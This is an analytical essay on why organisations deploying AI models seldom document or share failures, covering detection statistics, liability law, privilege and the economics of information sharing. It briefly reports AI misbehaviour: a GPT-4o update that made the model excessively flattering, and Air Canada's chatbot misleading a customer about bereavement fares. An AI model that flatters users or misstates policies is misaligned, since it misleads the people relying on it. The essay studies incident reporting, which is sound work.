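Here z₁ is 1.96, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 summaries in each period, as stated earlier.

The formula for the number of checks needed divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so small changes take disproportionately many checks to detect. Detecting a jump from 2% to 10% would take about 134 checks in each period, while detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% would take about 13,800.

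If a reviewer needs ten minutes to compare a summary with its claim file, 7,600 checks will take her about 1,270 hours, or nearly eight months of full-time work. Few managers would pay for that unless they already suspected a problem. If the insurer instead checked 100 summaries a week for six weeks before the update and six weeks after, it would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the rise. These figures also assume that the reviewer catches every error. If she overlooks a third of the missing exclusions, she will need about 5,800 checks in each period.

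An insurer that already knew from long experience that its normal error rate was 2% would need only about 1,750 new checks. It could need even fewer if it knew which claims to check. Suppose exclusions apply to a fifth of claims and somebody can pick those claims out in advance. The error rate among them rises from 10% to 15%, so about 680 checks in each period are enough. An experienced handler can probably pick out many of those claims, so her knowledge could make the measurement practical even if she can't put it into words.

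The insurer would also have to find out which summaries were wrong, which in many businesses takes a long time. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams that run AI agents, reports that programmers get quick feedback from testing their code, while a team working on insurance approvals learned of errors only through financial losses or delays for patients. The model may have changed again by the time such errors are discovered.

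Automated checks can also fail silently. For months, 67 of the checks on Wu's personal assistant ran empty code and passed every time. He found out only because he deliberately introduced a fault to test a new check and the check raised no alarm. During a 60-day backup failure, the operating system blocked his diagnostic tools from reading the files they were meant to inspect. The tools returned nothing, and his system logged this as normal. He later reviewed 15 of his incidents and concluded that his existing audit could not have fully caught any of them in advance. In 12 cases, the cause was something he had never thought to check.

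### How teams find and record failures

In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, an interview study from before ChatGPT, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) spoke to 18 engineers who kept machine-learning models running in fields such as banking, advertising and self-driving cars. Seven complained about knowledge that existed only in colleagues' heads, which the researchers call "undocumented tribal knowledge". At one company, the developer who best understood part of a system had left, and nobody touched that part because it was already running. Another engineer said that his team learned faster than it could document, and that people soon lost track of the documentation it did write.

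The same interviews also show that teams wrote a good deal down. Several companies put an engineer on call for each model, who wrote a report at the end of each shift on the main problems and how the team had fixed them. Most of the bugs that Shankar and colleagues heard about seemed peculiar to one company, such as apostrophes left in a language model's input, but the symptoms were more alike. Several different bugs, for example, made a model do much worse in use than in testing. This suggests that a description of symptoms would often be useful to another company even if the fix would not.

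Pan and colleagues' more recent study combined 20 interviews with a survey of people working on 86 systems that were in production or on trial between April and November 2025. The sample includes both companies that use their own agents and suppliers that build agents for clients, so it does not describe deployers alone. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question on evaluation, 74% relied on people to check the output. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test questions with known answers. The other five had built one, but their tests were too specific to the task for other organisations to reuse easily, which is a problem for proposals to share failures as test cases. One team used no automated evaluation and adjusted each client's agent by hand in response to feedback. Much of what that team knows about failures is probably contained in its settings, with no record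 of why it chose them.

For large numbers of incidents, the best source is a provider. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. It is the source of the earlier figure that people reported 38.3% of incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Part of the gap may reflect how new the generative AI services were, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. But users often reported invalid answers, where the service ran normally and returned something wrong. Microsoft's engineers had mostly adapted their monitors from other kinds of cloud software, for which a reply without an error code is usually a sign that the service worked correctly.

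Chen and colleagues also found that engineers often removed a symptom before anyone dealt with its cause. Of the serious incidents they studied closely, 22.4% ended with an improvised fix and another 19.7% cleared up without intervention. Once a service works again, its engineers have less reason to write an explanation. But the study can't show how often they skip it, because the researchers selected only incidents that already had a detailed account of the cause.

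Many deployers have no basic process for recording problems with AI. In August 2025 BSI polled more than 850 senior business leaders in seven countries. According to BSI's *Firms 'sleepwalking' into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025), only 32% said that their organisation had a process for logging problems or inaccuracies with AI tools, and 29% said it had a process for managing AI incidents. Senior leaders may not know about informal records, such as a spreadsheet that the claims department keeps, so the poll may have missed them. The figures may also be out of date, because the share who said that formal processes controlled their use of AI rose from 15% to 47% in the six months before the poll. Even so, the poll results suggest a more ordinary problem than Polanyi's, which is that employees who could describe a failure may have nowhere to record it.

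### What a log leaves out

Some teams do keep thorough records. They write post-mortems, which explain what went wrong and why, and store a trace of each run with the prompt, the model's output and every tool it used. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, these teams should have little trouble sharing what they learn.

Wu's work supports this objection. He published a post-mortem for each of his 22 failures, identifying what triggered the failure, what spread it and what hid it. He wrote them with help from Claude, so the work of writing is a weaker excuse than it used to be. Some of his lessons also apply well beyond his system. For example, anyone who runs a similar assistant can check whether error messages can be passed to the next model as data. But Wu owns the system and is its only user, so he had no customers or employer to worry about when he published.

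A trace alone is much less informative than a post-mortem. The insurer's trace would include the claim file, the prompt and a summary without the exclusion. It would not show that the provider had updated the model, or that handlers had stopped opening the original policies because two colleagues were on leave. Sidhu and colleagues therefore want organisations to preserve organisational as well as technical records, including who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to apply. They add that deployers may be unable to monitor some technical information, such as everything a user has put into the model's context.

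Even complete technical records may not show what caused a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need, including activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used. It also discusses an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had trained the model and had full access to it, but could only suggest that several changes that looked beneficial separately had combined badly. A deployer who noticed the same problem would have had much less information to work with.

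AI tools can help people search logs, but they are less reliable at explaining failures. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), engineers at Westermo used AI agents to investigate software tests that had failed overnight. They valued the log entries the agents found, even when they rejected the agents' explanation of the cause, but some plausible but wrong explanations risked misleading them. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method that replays an agent's recorded run and ranks the steps most likely to have caused the failure. Its developers report that it tends to attribute failures to early steps, and they have not yet validated it on production traces.

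The recipient of a deployer's logs often couldn't tell from them why a failure happened, but doesn't always need to know. The insurer could write, "Since the middle of March, this model's claim summaries have more often left out policy exclusions." That sentence contains no personal data and no theory about the cause, and another insurer could test it on its own files the same day. To write it, the insurer would only need to notice the change, so the difficulty of detecting failures is a more serious obstacle than the difficulty of explaining them.

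### What tacitness does not explain

Tacitness is a much better explanation for some unshared failures than for others. It has little to do with jailbreaks, since the deployer's logs contain their exact wording. It also can't explain why companies omit already public incidents from their filings.

People can also describe a great deal when asked. Teams explained their systems and recurring problems in interviews of 30 to 90 minutes with Pan and colleagues, who had promised confidentiality and published only anonymous, combined results. The researchers also found it hard to recruit companies because production agents are usually proprietary. Microsoft's records contained causes, fixes and engineers' discussions, but company policy required Chen and colleagues to hide the actual number of incidents. In both cases, people had put the knowledge into words, but their companies limited who could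 have it.

Even knowledge that experts can't put into words may be becoming easier to extract. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes how a language model can analyze experts' decisions, put the knowledge behind them into words and help teach it to novices. Experts then don't have to explain their own reasoning, which many do badly. An insurer could try this on its handlers' corrections, but only if it had saved them along with the original summaries. The result might still apply only to that insurer, because it would describe how its own staff handle its claims.

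The argument from tacitness is therefore strongest for drift and silent errors, where usually nobody has noticed the failure or bothered to write it down. This is partly because outsiders don't ask about such failures. Von Hippel reasons that people have more incentive to make information easier to transfer when others ask for it often. Nobody outside the insurer has ever asked the engineer about missing exclusions, so she has no reason to turn "fixes the thin ones" into something a stranger could use.

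## Liability and the written record of a failure

If the insurer's engineer decides to write a full account of the missing exclusions after all, the company's lawyer may well ask her to wait. Other engineers could learn from a clear account what went wrong, when the company found out and what it did next, but someone suing the insurer would want the same information. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that AI incident reports become more sensitive as they become more useful.

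### McGregor's argument

Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, expected companies and governments to build up a shared record of failures alongside his own. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, concedes that after eight years this has not happened in the way he hoped. He thinks liability explains much of the companies' reluctance, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

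1. An incident record documents harm.
2. Harm is an element of a tort claim, which is a civil claim for compensation for a wrong.
3. A person who sues may be able to obtain the company's records through discovery.
4. So the companies best able to explain AI failures have the most reason not to document them.

McGregor cites a March 2026 verdict as evidence that the danger is growing. A jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the result. He also mentions a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide and a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. These companies all built the products in dispute. A deployer that buys its model, as the insurer does, is more likely to face a claim that it was careless or broke a contract, so the cases are weaker evidence that the danger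 is growing for deployers.

Incidents involve harm almost by definition, but much of what deployers know concerns flaws, near misses and drift, which may not have harmed anyone yet. McGregor notes that many companies already collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, that avoid the language of harm. Avoiding that language probably gives them little legal protection, because discovery depends on whether a document is relevant to the case, and a bug report titled "thin summaries" would be just as relevant as one titled "incident".

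The second premise is correct, but harm is only one element of a negligence claim. The person suing must also show that the company owed a duty of care, was careless, and caused the loss by being careless. A record of errors doesn't prove all of this on its own. For example, the insurer might show that its handlers missed more exclusions when they read the files unaided.

The third premise describes American law fairly well. Each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant material that is not privileged, if the request is proportionate to the case and not too costly to meet, and can question the other side's employees under oath. Many disputes never get that far because they settle early or involve too little money to justify hiring a lawyer.

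Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the legal danger of a record outweighs its value to the company. Companies often seem to judge that it doesn't. Microsoft kept detailed accounts of what caused its AI services to fail, and engineers at several companies wrote up the main problems after each on-call shift. McGregor's argument therefore better explains why companies keep their records private than why they would have none.

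### How a family could use the write-up

Suppose the provider updates the model on 16 March. On 14 April the insurer approves a claim from a family whose house stood empty for more than 60 days, because the summary omits the exclusion for houses left empty that long. The handler notices the general problem on 27 April, and the engineer changes the prompt two days later. On 4 May she circulates a one-page note in which she explains that summaries have been omitting exclusions more often since mid-March, that nobody has rechecked the claims approved since then, and that a weekly test would catch a repeat. The family pays its builder on 1 June. Two weeks later the insurer finds the exclusion and demands its $20,000 back, and the family sues.

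The family can use the note to show that the insurer knew by 4 May that recent approvals might be wrong. Without it, the insurer could argue that it first learned of a problem when it reopened the family's file in June.

The note also helps prove delay. Four weeks passed between the note and the payment to the builder, and a phone call in that time would have let the family hold back the money. Their lawyer would ask each manager who received the note what he or she did in those weeks.

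Suppose another update in September brings the omissions back and harms a second family. Whether a company was careless depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the danger. The May note describes this failure and names the weekly test as a precaution. If the insurer never introduced that test, it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the September failure.

What a company knew can also increase how much it may owe. The Ninth Circuit's *In Re Aircrash in Bali, Indonesia* (1989) concerned a Pan Am flight that hit a mountain in 1974. The trial judge let the jury see Pan Am's own report on its safety problems, dated the day after the crash. The appeals court upheld that decision because seven of the report's eight authors were experienced Pan Am crew members writing about matters within their jobs, so the report counted as the airline's own admission. The jury found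 that management had committed willful misconduct in entrusting the flight to its captain, and this finding removed a treaty limit on damages of $75,000 per passenger. It is unclear from the opinion how much the report influenced the jury.

A plaintiff can't always use such records. According to LexPlug's *Cameron v. Otto Bock Orthopedic Industry, Inc*, a brief of a case against a prosthetics company, reports of other failures can help prove a design defect only if those failures happened in "substantially similar" circumstances. So the note about exclusions might not help a customer much if their summary gave the wrong date for a fire.

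The family could also prove much of its case without the note. It could ask for the claim file, the faulty summary and the history of changes to the prompt, and its lawyer could question the engineer. But a family that receives a demand for money may not know that a language model was involved, and so may not know to ask for these things. American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they don't generally require it to write a report. A cautious lawyer's safest course is therefore to limit the record before anyone writes it.

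### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused the refund.

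In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

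The decision doesn't discuss who built the chatbot or the model behind it, because the airline was responsible for its website either way. The insurer shouldn't count on a better result if it blames its provider's model for omitting the exclusion. Like Moffatt, the family could argue that it relied on what a company told it, although insurance and contract law would also affect the result. A small-claims decision from one Canadian province doesn't bind courts there or elsewhere.

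Moffatt won without any internal record of how the chatbot worked. A screenshot of the conversation was enough to show what it had promised. Moffatt also had an email in which an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Rivers based his finding of negligence mainly on the airline's failure to explain why customers should trust one part of its website over another, though a lawyer might still treat the email as a warning against candour.

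Air Canada's contract defence failed because the airline did not produce the terms it relied on. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and Rivers inferred that any such evidence would not have helped it. He accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 per flight and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages. A record of careful testing might at least have given the airline some evidence about its standard of care.

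### What legal privilege covers

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, describe two American legal protections that companies use after a cyber-attack. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, including those with outside experts whose help the lawyer needs. Work-product protection covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they reasonably expect litigation. A court can override work-product protection if the other side has a substantial need for the material and can't get an equivalent without undue hardship.

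If the engineer emails the insurer's lawyer to ask whether the company could be liable for the April claims, the email is probably privileged, but the facts in it are not. The family can still ask when the summaries got worse and demand the logs.

Her note of 4 May is much more exposed to disclosure, because she wrote it to help colleagues fix the summaries. Courts can apply this distinction strictly, as one did to Capital One after a 2019 breach of 100 million customers' data. The bank hired a law firm the day after it discovered the breach, and the security company Mandiant investigated under the firm's direction. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers, who then shared it with the board and some technical staff. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers who were suing, because the bank had not shown that it would have commissioned a substantially different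 report without the prospect of a lawsuit.

Routine monitoring has even less protection. The health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014, before its 2015 breach, but a court didn't allow it because the audits were a normal business function. By the same reasoning, a deployer that counts its model's errors every month should expect that a plaintiff could see the counts, even if a lawyer supervises the counting.

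Sharing a privileged document can also end its protection. Disclosure to any outsider may waive attorney-client privilege, while work-product protection usually survives unless the document reaches an adversary. Courts disagree about whether sharing a document with a regulator waives protection. Exceptions cover parties with a common legal interest and some reports about cyber-attacks, but an insurer that wants to send a privileged analysis to its model provider would have trouble relying on them, because it may later want to sue the provider.

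### What Rule 407 covers

The Minnesota Supreme Court said in 1883 that a repair made after an accident should not count as an admission of fault. It reasoned that a careful person may add a safeguard even if he was not careless before the accident, and that using the safeguard against him would be "an inducement for continued negligence". *Who Knew?* (Boyko and Vacca, 2007) traces how this idea became Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have copied in some form.

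Under the current wording in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a plaintiff may not prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning by pointing to a later measure that would have made the injury less likely. The court may still admit evidence of the measure for other purposes, such as challenging a witness's truthfulness or showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. Such measures include repairs, design changes, warnings and new company rules, according to vLex's *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*. The engineer's prompt change would very likely qualify.

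The engineer's note would probably not be excluded from evidence. Boyko and Vacca found that a slim majority of jurisdictions admit investigations and reports made after an accident, because an investigation alone doesn't make an accident less likely. Some courts admit part of a report and exclude the rest. In *Rigsbee v. City County of Honolulu* (2019), a U.S. District Court judge admitted an internal report on a line-of-duty death but excluded its recommendations. A court that took this approach would let the family read the engineer's account of the failure to the jury, but would exclude her proposal for a weekly test.

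A 1997 committee note, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 407*, explains that the rule covers only changes made after the occurrence that caused the plaintiff's loss. The rule therefore doesn't protect the prompt change of 29 April in the second family's lawsuit over the September failure. In the first family's case, protection might depend on whether the court treated the faulty approval in April or the payment to the builder in June as the occurrence.

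Courts also disagree about whether to exclude evidence of an improvement when the company, like the engineer, made it without knowing that the plaintiff existed. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) contrasts two medical device cases. In one, an appeals court excluded evidence of a new warning label and called the manufacturer's motive for it irrelevant. In the other, a trial judge required a causal connection between the plaintiff's injury and the later measure, since otherwise a change made ten years afterwards might qualify for exclusion. The insurer could not predict which view its judge would take.

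Rule 407 also controls only what a plaintiff may use at trial, so the family can still obtain records of the change through discovery. The rule may not affect behaviour much, either. Boyko and Vacca quote a Wisconsin court that found no empirical evidence that people know about the rule or act on it. The court thought most people would rather fix a defect than face a series of lawsuits from new victims. This is also a fair objection to McGregor's argument, which likewise assumes that companies adjust their conduct to rules of evidence.

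### Europe's new product liability rules

Courts in much of Europe have traditionally given plaintiffs less access to a company's internal documents than American courts do. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), narrows that difference for people harmed by defective products, including software. As Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains, claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but a defendant must hand over relevant evidence once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and take trade secrets into account.

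If a defendant refuses to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. This presumption resembles the inference Rivers drew against Air Canada. It makes withholding evidence a serious risk, but it puts less pressure on a company that never created the evidence.

The directive did not yet apply at the start of December 2026. According to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe’s Product Liability Rules Adopted*, member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the old rules, so the first disputes about disclosure may take some time to reach the courts.

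The directive will often not cover deployers. It mainly makes manufacturers liable, along with importers and some other suppliers, and a company that only uses an AI system in its own work is usually none of these. But ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, though not for lost money. A European family in the same position could therefore not use the directive to recover $20,000 from the insurer, and Moffatt's claim for an air fare would also fail under it. Both would have to rely on national contract or negligence law, and on whatever access to evidence it allows.

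The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that the European Commission withdrew, would have let courts order users of high-risk AI systems, as well as providers, to disclose evidence in cases about fault. In October 2026, Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new attempt (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). Later that month, Stanciuc reported that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back (*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

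### Supplier contracts and personal data

The insurer's contract with its model provider could restrict what the insurer reports even if no customer sues. Confidentiality clauses commonly cover non-public information about the provider's product, and a broad clause might cover test results or known faults. These clauses usually exempt disclosures that the law requires, so they restrict voluntary warnings more than mandatory reports.

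In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. The protected party often has to give prompt notice of a claim, let the other side run the defence, and avoid admitting liability without permission. If the provider has promised to indemnify the insurer, a frank public account of the missing exclusions could put that protection at risk. Liability insurance policies often contain similar conditions.

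Contracts can also give deployers a reason to keep records. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. A client in that position, or one that hopes to claim under an indemnity, needs evidence of what the system did and when it changed. The deployer will therefore probably keep a careful private file and show it only to its supplier during a dispute. It is hard to establish how often this happens because most such contracts are confidential.

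The insurer's logs also contain personal data, including names, addresses and sometimes medical details. European data protection law requires a legal basis for sharing these data and limits how long the insurer may keep them. If the insurer expects a lawsuit, however, it must preserve whatever may be relevant. A company that routinely deletes its logs after a month may be acting lawfully and still lose the only evidence of a slow decline in accuracy.

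Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, propose removing personal information, business secrets and the reporting company's identity from Indian telecoms companies' reports before they enter a shared repository. They doubt that this would be enough, and suspect that operators in a competitive market will also want legal protection before they share AI failures. Many failures can be described without raising a privacy problem, in a one-sentence warning that mentions no customer. Privacy law therefore doesn't explain why an insurer with good reason to withhold its claim files would also withhold such a warning.

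### Reporting as evidence of care

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, believes that the incentive McGregor describes can be reversed. It wants a US national database, with mandatory reporting of the most serious events and voluntary reporting of near misses and operational failures. Caroline Jeanmarie, its director of US AI governance, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that a well-designed system would reduce the risk of litigation. A company that is sued has to show that it acted reasonably, and it has "documented evidence of due diligence" if it took part in industry-wide monitoring, learned from other companies' reports and made improvements.

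Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned in the same article that reporting could lead to litigation. Neither of them offered data, and both could be right about different companies. A record is most dangerous to a company that doesn't act on it. The insurer did nothing for four weeks, so the engineer's note is the best document against it, but the note would have been the best document in its defence if it had reopened the March and April files on 5 May and warned the family before paying the builder.

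Official guidance may gradually strengthen Jeanmarie's case. Hoefer describes voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. The practices include tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and after-action reports. The guidance is for developers, but if similar practices became normal among deployers, a court might treat a failure to investigate as a sign of carelessness.

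### When lawyers run the investigation

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have in-house lawyers translate them into new engineering requirements, in a way that doesn't increase liability. The best evidence about how this might work comes from cybersecurity, where lawyers already run many investigations. Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others involved in responding to cyber-attacks.

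None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of their cases had produced a written report before the Capital One decision, and at least three-quarters now did not. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations, because if an investigator proposes nine improvements and the client makes only three, a later victim can cite the other six.

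Many of the lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, but investigators mostly disagreed. They said that lawyers passed on technical advice inaccurately, that the staff who heard it might leave, and that technical teams had nothing to show senior managers when asking for money. One pointed out that nobody can read out a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures were the least likely to be explained in writing.

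Interviews can't establish how common these practices are across companies, and some of the law firms had a commercial interest in making privilege seem essential. Still, lawyers and investigators agreed that fear of disclosure now limits what people write after an attack, which directly supports McGregor's conclusion. The findings about work done before an attack are less favourable to him. Although plaintiffs can usually obtain security tests and risk assessments, most interviewees thought that companies did them anyway, because preventing an attack mattered more than the legal risk. Some lawyers did soften the wording or leave a damning assessment in draft. Routine checks on an AI system look more like these assessments than like a breach investigation, so fear of lawsuits may distort the checks without stopping companies from running them.

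McGregor's proposal is better than the practice that Schwarcz and colleagues criticise, since he wants companies to collect more information about failures and make sure engineers use it. Schwarcz and colleagues' study also excluded in-house lawyers, who may know the company's systems better than an outside firm and have more reason to care whether the same failure happens again. But McGregor's plan has the same problem that defeated Capital One in court. If the main purpose of the process is to improve the product, a court may decide that its records are ordinary business documents. The company could strengthen its claim to privilege by limiting the engineers' involvement, but then they would learn less.

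At the insurer, the lawyer might reduce the whole episode to an instruction to test, before any model update goes live, whether summaries name every applicable exclusion. The engineers could follow it, and the insurer would admit nothing about March and April. Little in it would stop the insurer from sharing it with a competitor. The competitor would then know what to test for, but not that a real update had caused the failure, how often it occurred, or which model to check first.

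## Competition and who gains from sharing

The insurer would need only a minute to email a competitor its own lawyer's instruction about testing model updates, and the legal risk would be small. But the competitor would gain a useful test, and the insurer might get nothing back.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that an organisation that shares an AI incident suffers the downsides, such as bad publicity, while everyone who learns from it benefits. Each organisation is therefore tempted to read other organisations' reports without writing its own, and if all of them do this, no one shares any reports. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) call this "a classic collective action problem" in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* and think it is worst when companies can't trust their competitors to share similar incidents.

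Both papers are about developers, which often compete for the same customers. Sharing has the same kinds of drawbacks for deployers, but many deployers of a single model are not competitors. They might include a hospital, a law firm and an insurer.

### A pool of twenty deployers

Suppose 20 deployers use the same model. Reporting a failure costs the deployer that reports it $60,000, including staff time, legal review and the risk of a lawsuit or bad press, and saves each of the other 19 deployers $10,000.

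In an open pool, anyone can read the reports. Each report saves the other 19 deployers a total of $190,000 but leaves the deployer that files it $60,000 worse off, so the group gains $130,000. Trust doesn't solve this, because even if the other 19 all file reports, the last deployer is still $60,000 better off reading them and staying silent.

In a members-only pool, a deployer has to file a report before it can read any. If all 20 deployers file one, each pays $60,000 and saves $190,000, for a net gain of $130,000. Trust does matter here, because a deployer gains from filing only if at least seven others also file, so the first few members have to believe that more will follow.

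Suppose the deployers are rivals, and every $10,000 that a peer saves costs a report's author $2,000 in lost advantage. A report that saves 19 peers $10,000 each then costs its author another $38,000.

| Illustrative result | No lost advantage | $2,000 lost per $10,000 saved |
|---|---|---|
| Open pool, one report: the author | −$60,000 | −$98,000 |
| Open pool, one report: all 20 together | +$130,000 | +$92,000 |
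| Members-only pool, 20 reports: each member | +$130,000 | +$92,000 |

The right-hand column assumes that customers receive the lost $38,000 as lower prices. If it went to the other deployers as extra business, a deployer that wrote a single report would still lose $98,000, but the group would still gain $130,000.

Competition makes the open pool even less attractive, but members of the members-only pool would keep gaining until the lost advantage reached about $6,800 for every $10,000 saved. With these figures, the rule about who can read the reports matters more than whether the readers are rivals.

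The members-only result depends on every report being new and useful. If the 20 reports described only five different failures, with four members reporting each, a member would learn of only four new failures. It would save $40,000 but lose $20,000 overall. A member could also file a vague report that cost $5,000 and helped nobody. If the others still filed useful reports, it would gain $185,000 instead of $130,000. If everyone filed vague reports, each member would lose $5,000, so somebody would have to check the quality of the reports.

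The figures also leave out anything a company learns from publishing its own report, so they may be too pessimistic. If the insurer's warning persuaded five similar insurers to split the work of measuring the error rate with it, the insurer could avoid about 6,300 of its 7,600 checks. At ten minutes a check and $60 an hour, that would save it about $63,000, slightly more than the assumed cost of the report. But it would save this money only if it would otherwise have done all the checks itself, which few companies would.

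The figures also exclude anyone outside the pool. A report that stops another insurer from demanding $20,000 back from a family greatly benefits that family, but the benefit doesn't appear in any deployer's accounts.

### Free riding between firms that don't compete

Economists studied similar problems in cybersecurity two decades ago, when the US government was encouraging companies to join industry sharing centres. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each try to minimise the expected cost of a security breach plus what they spend to prevent one. For firm 1, this total is

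P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' spending on security, θ₂ is the fraction of its security information that firm 2 shares, L₁ is firm 1's loss from a breach, and P₁ is the probability of that breach. The probability falls when firm 1 spends more, and when firm 2 spends more and shares what it learns.

In the simplest version of the model, what one firm shares directly replaces some of the other's spending. Suppose each firm would spend $100,000 if it were alone. If each shares half of what it learns, both can cut their spending to $66,667 and remain just as safe, because each gets $33,333 worth of protection from the other. But if firm 1 stops sharing, firm 2 has to go back to spending $100,000. Firm 1 still benefits from half of that, so it needs to spend only $50,000, which is $16,667 less than when both shared. Firm 2 no longer gains anything from sharing, and if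 it stops too, both must spend $100,000 again.

Gordon and colleagues prove that if two firms can each choose how much to share, the only equilibrium in their model is for both to share nothing. This holds even though sharing is free and neither firm profits from the other's breaches. They left out that kind of rivalry to look for less obvious barriers.

So companies can have a reason to stay silent even if they don't fear lawyers or competitors. But the mechanism is narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues describe, because it requires the recipient to do less checking of its own and the sharer to depend on what that checking would have found. Two insurers with the same model could easily be in this position, but a hospital that warns a law firm about omissions probably isn't, because it never relied on the law firm's tests.

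The model also lets the firms choose only once. Companies that deal with each other for years can stop sharing with a partner that contributes nothing, which gives the partner a reason to contribute. Gordon and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which a central body charges each firm for the other's actual losses and pays it a fixed subsidy. Each firm would then want to minimise the total cost to both. But the central body would need to know how each firm's spending and sharing affect its risk to set the subsidy, and AI deployers often don't know this even about themselves.

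### When helping a rival pays

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, bring competition back into the analysis and reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two rivals first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. A firm that shares may lose customers if its failures leak. But its rival becomes more trustworthy to customers and can charge more, which eases the pressure on the first firm to keep its own price low.

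A simplified example shows how a firm can gain by helping its rival. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each sells 100 units minus its own price in dollars plus half its rival's price. Each will charge $66.67 and earn about $4,444. Suppose firm 1 then shares information about its failures and, as a result, sells one unit fewer at any given prices while its rival sells eight more. The rival raises its price to $70.80, which sends some customers back to firm 1. Firm 1 can then charge $67.20 and earn about $4,516. If the two products didn't compete, firm 1 would only lose sales by sharing, and its profit would fall from $2,500 to about $2,450.

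Gal-Or and Ghose predict that firms will share more when their products are closer substitutes, the opposite of what most managers would probably expect. Part of the firms' gain comes from higher prices. In their model, customers and firms together are still better off than without sharing, provided the firms don't use their cooperation to fix prices.

This result rests on strong assumptions. In the example, firm 1 gains only if its rival's sales rise by more than four times as much as its own sales fall. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that a firm sharing nothing would gain more from starting to share than it would lose through leaks, which nearly guarantees some sharing. If sharing instead made customers trust the rival less, neither firm would share anything.

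The model fits the insurer poorly. Policyholders may not know that an insurer uses AI, so receiving a competitor's list of failures is unlikely to make them trust it more. Gal-Or and Ghose also find that the incentive to share weakens when the shared information lowers a rival's cost on every sale, because the rival can then cut its prices. An insurer that misses exclusions pays claims it should have refused, so a competitor that fixes the problem could charge lower premiums. The model fits self-driving taxis better, because one company's crash may frighten passengers away from all of them.

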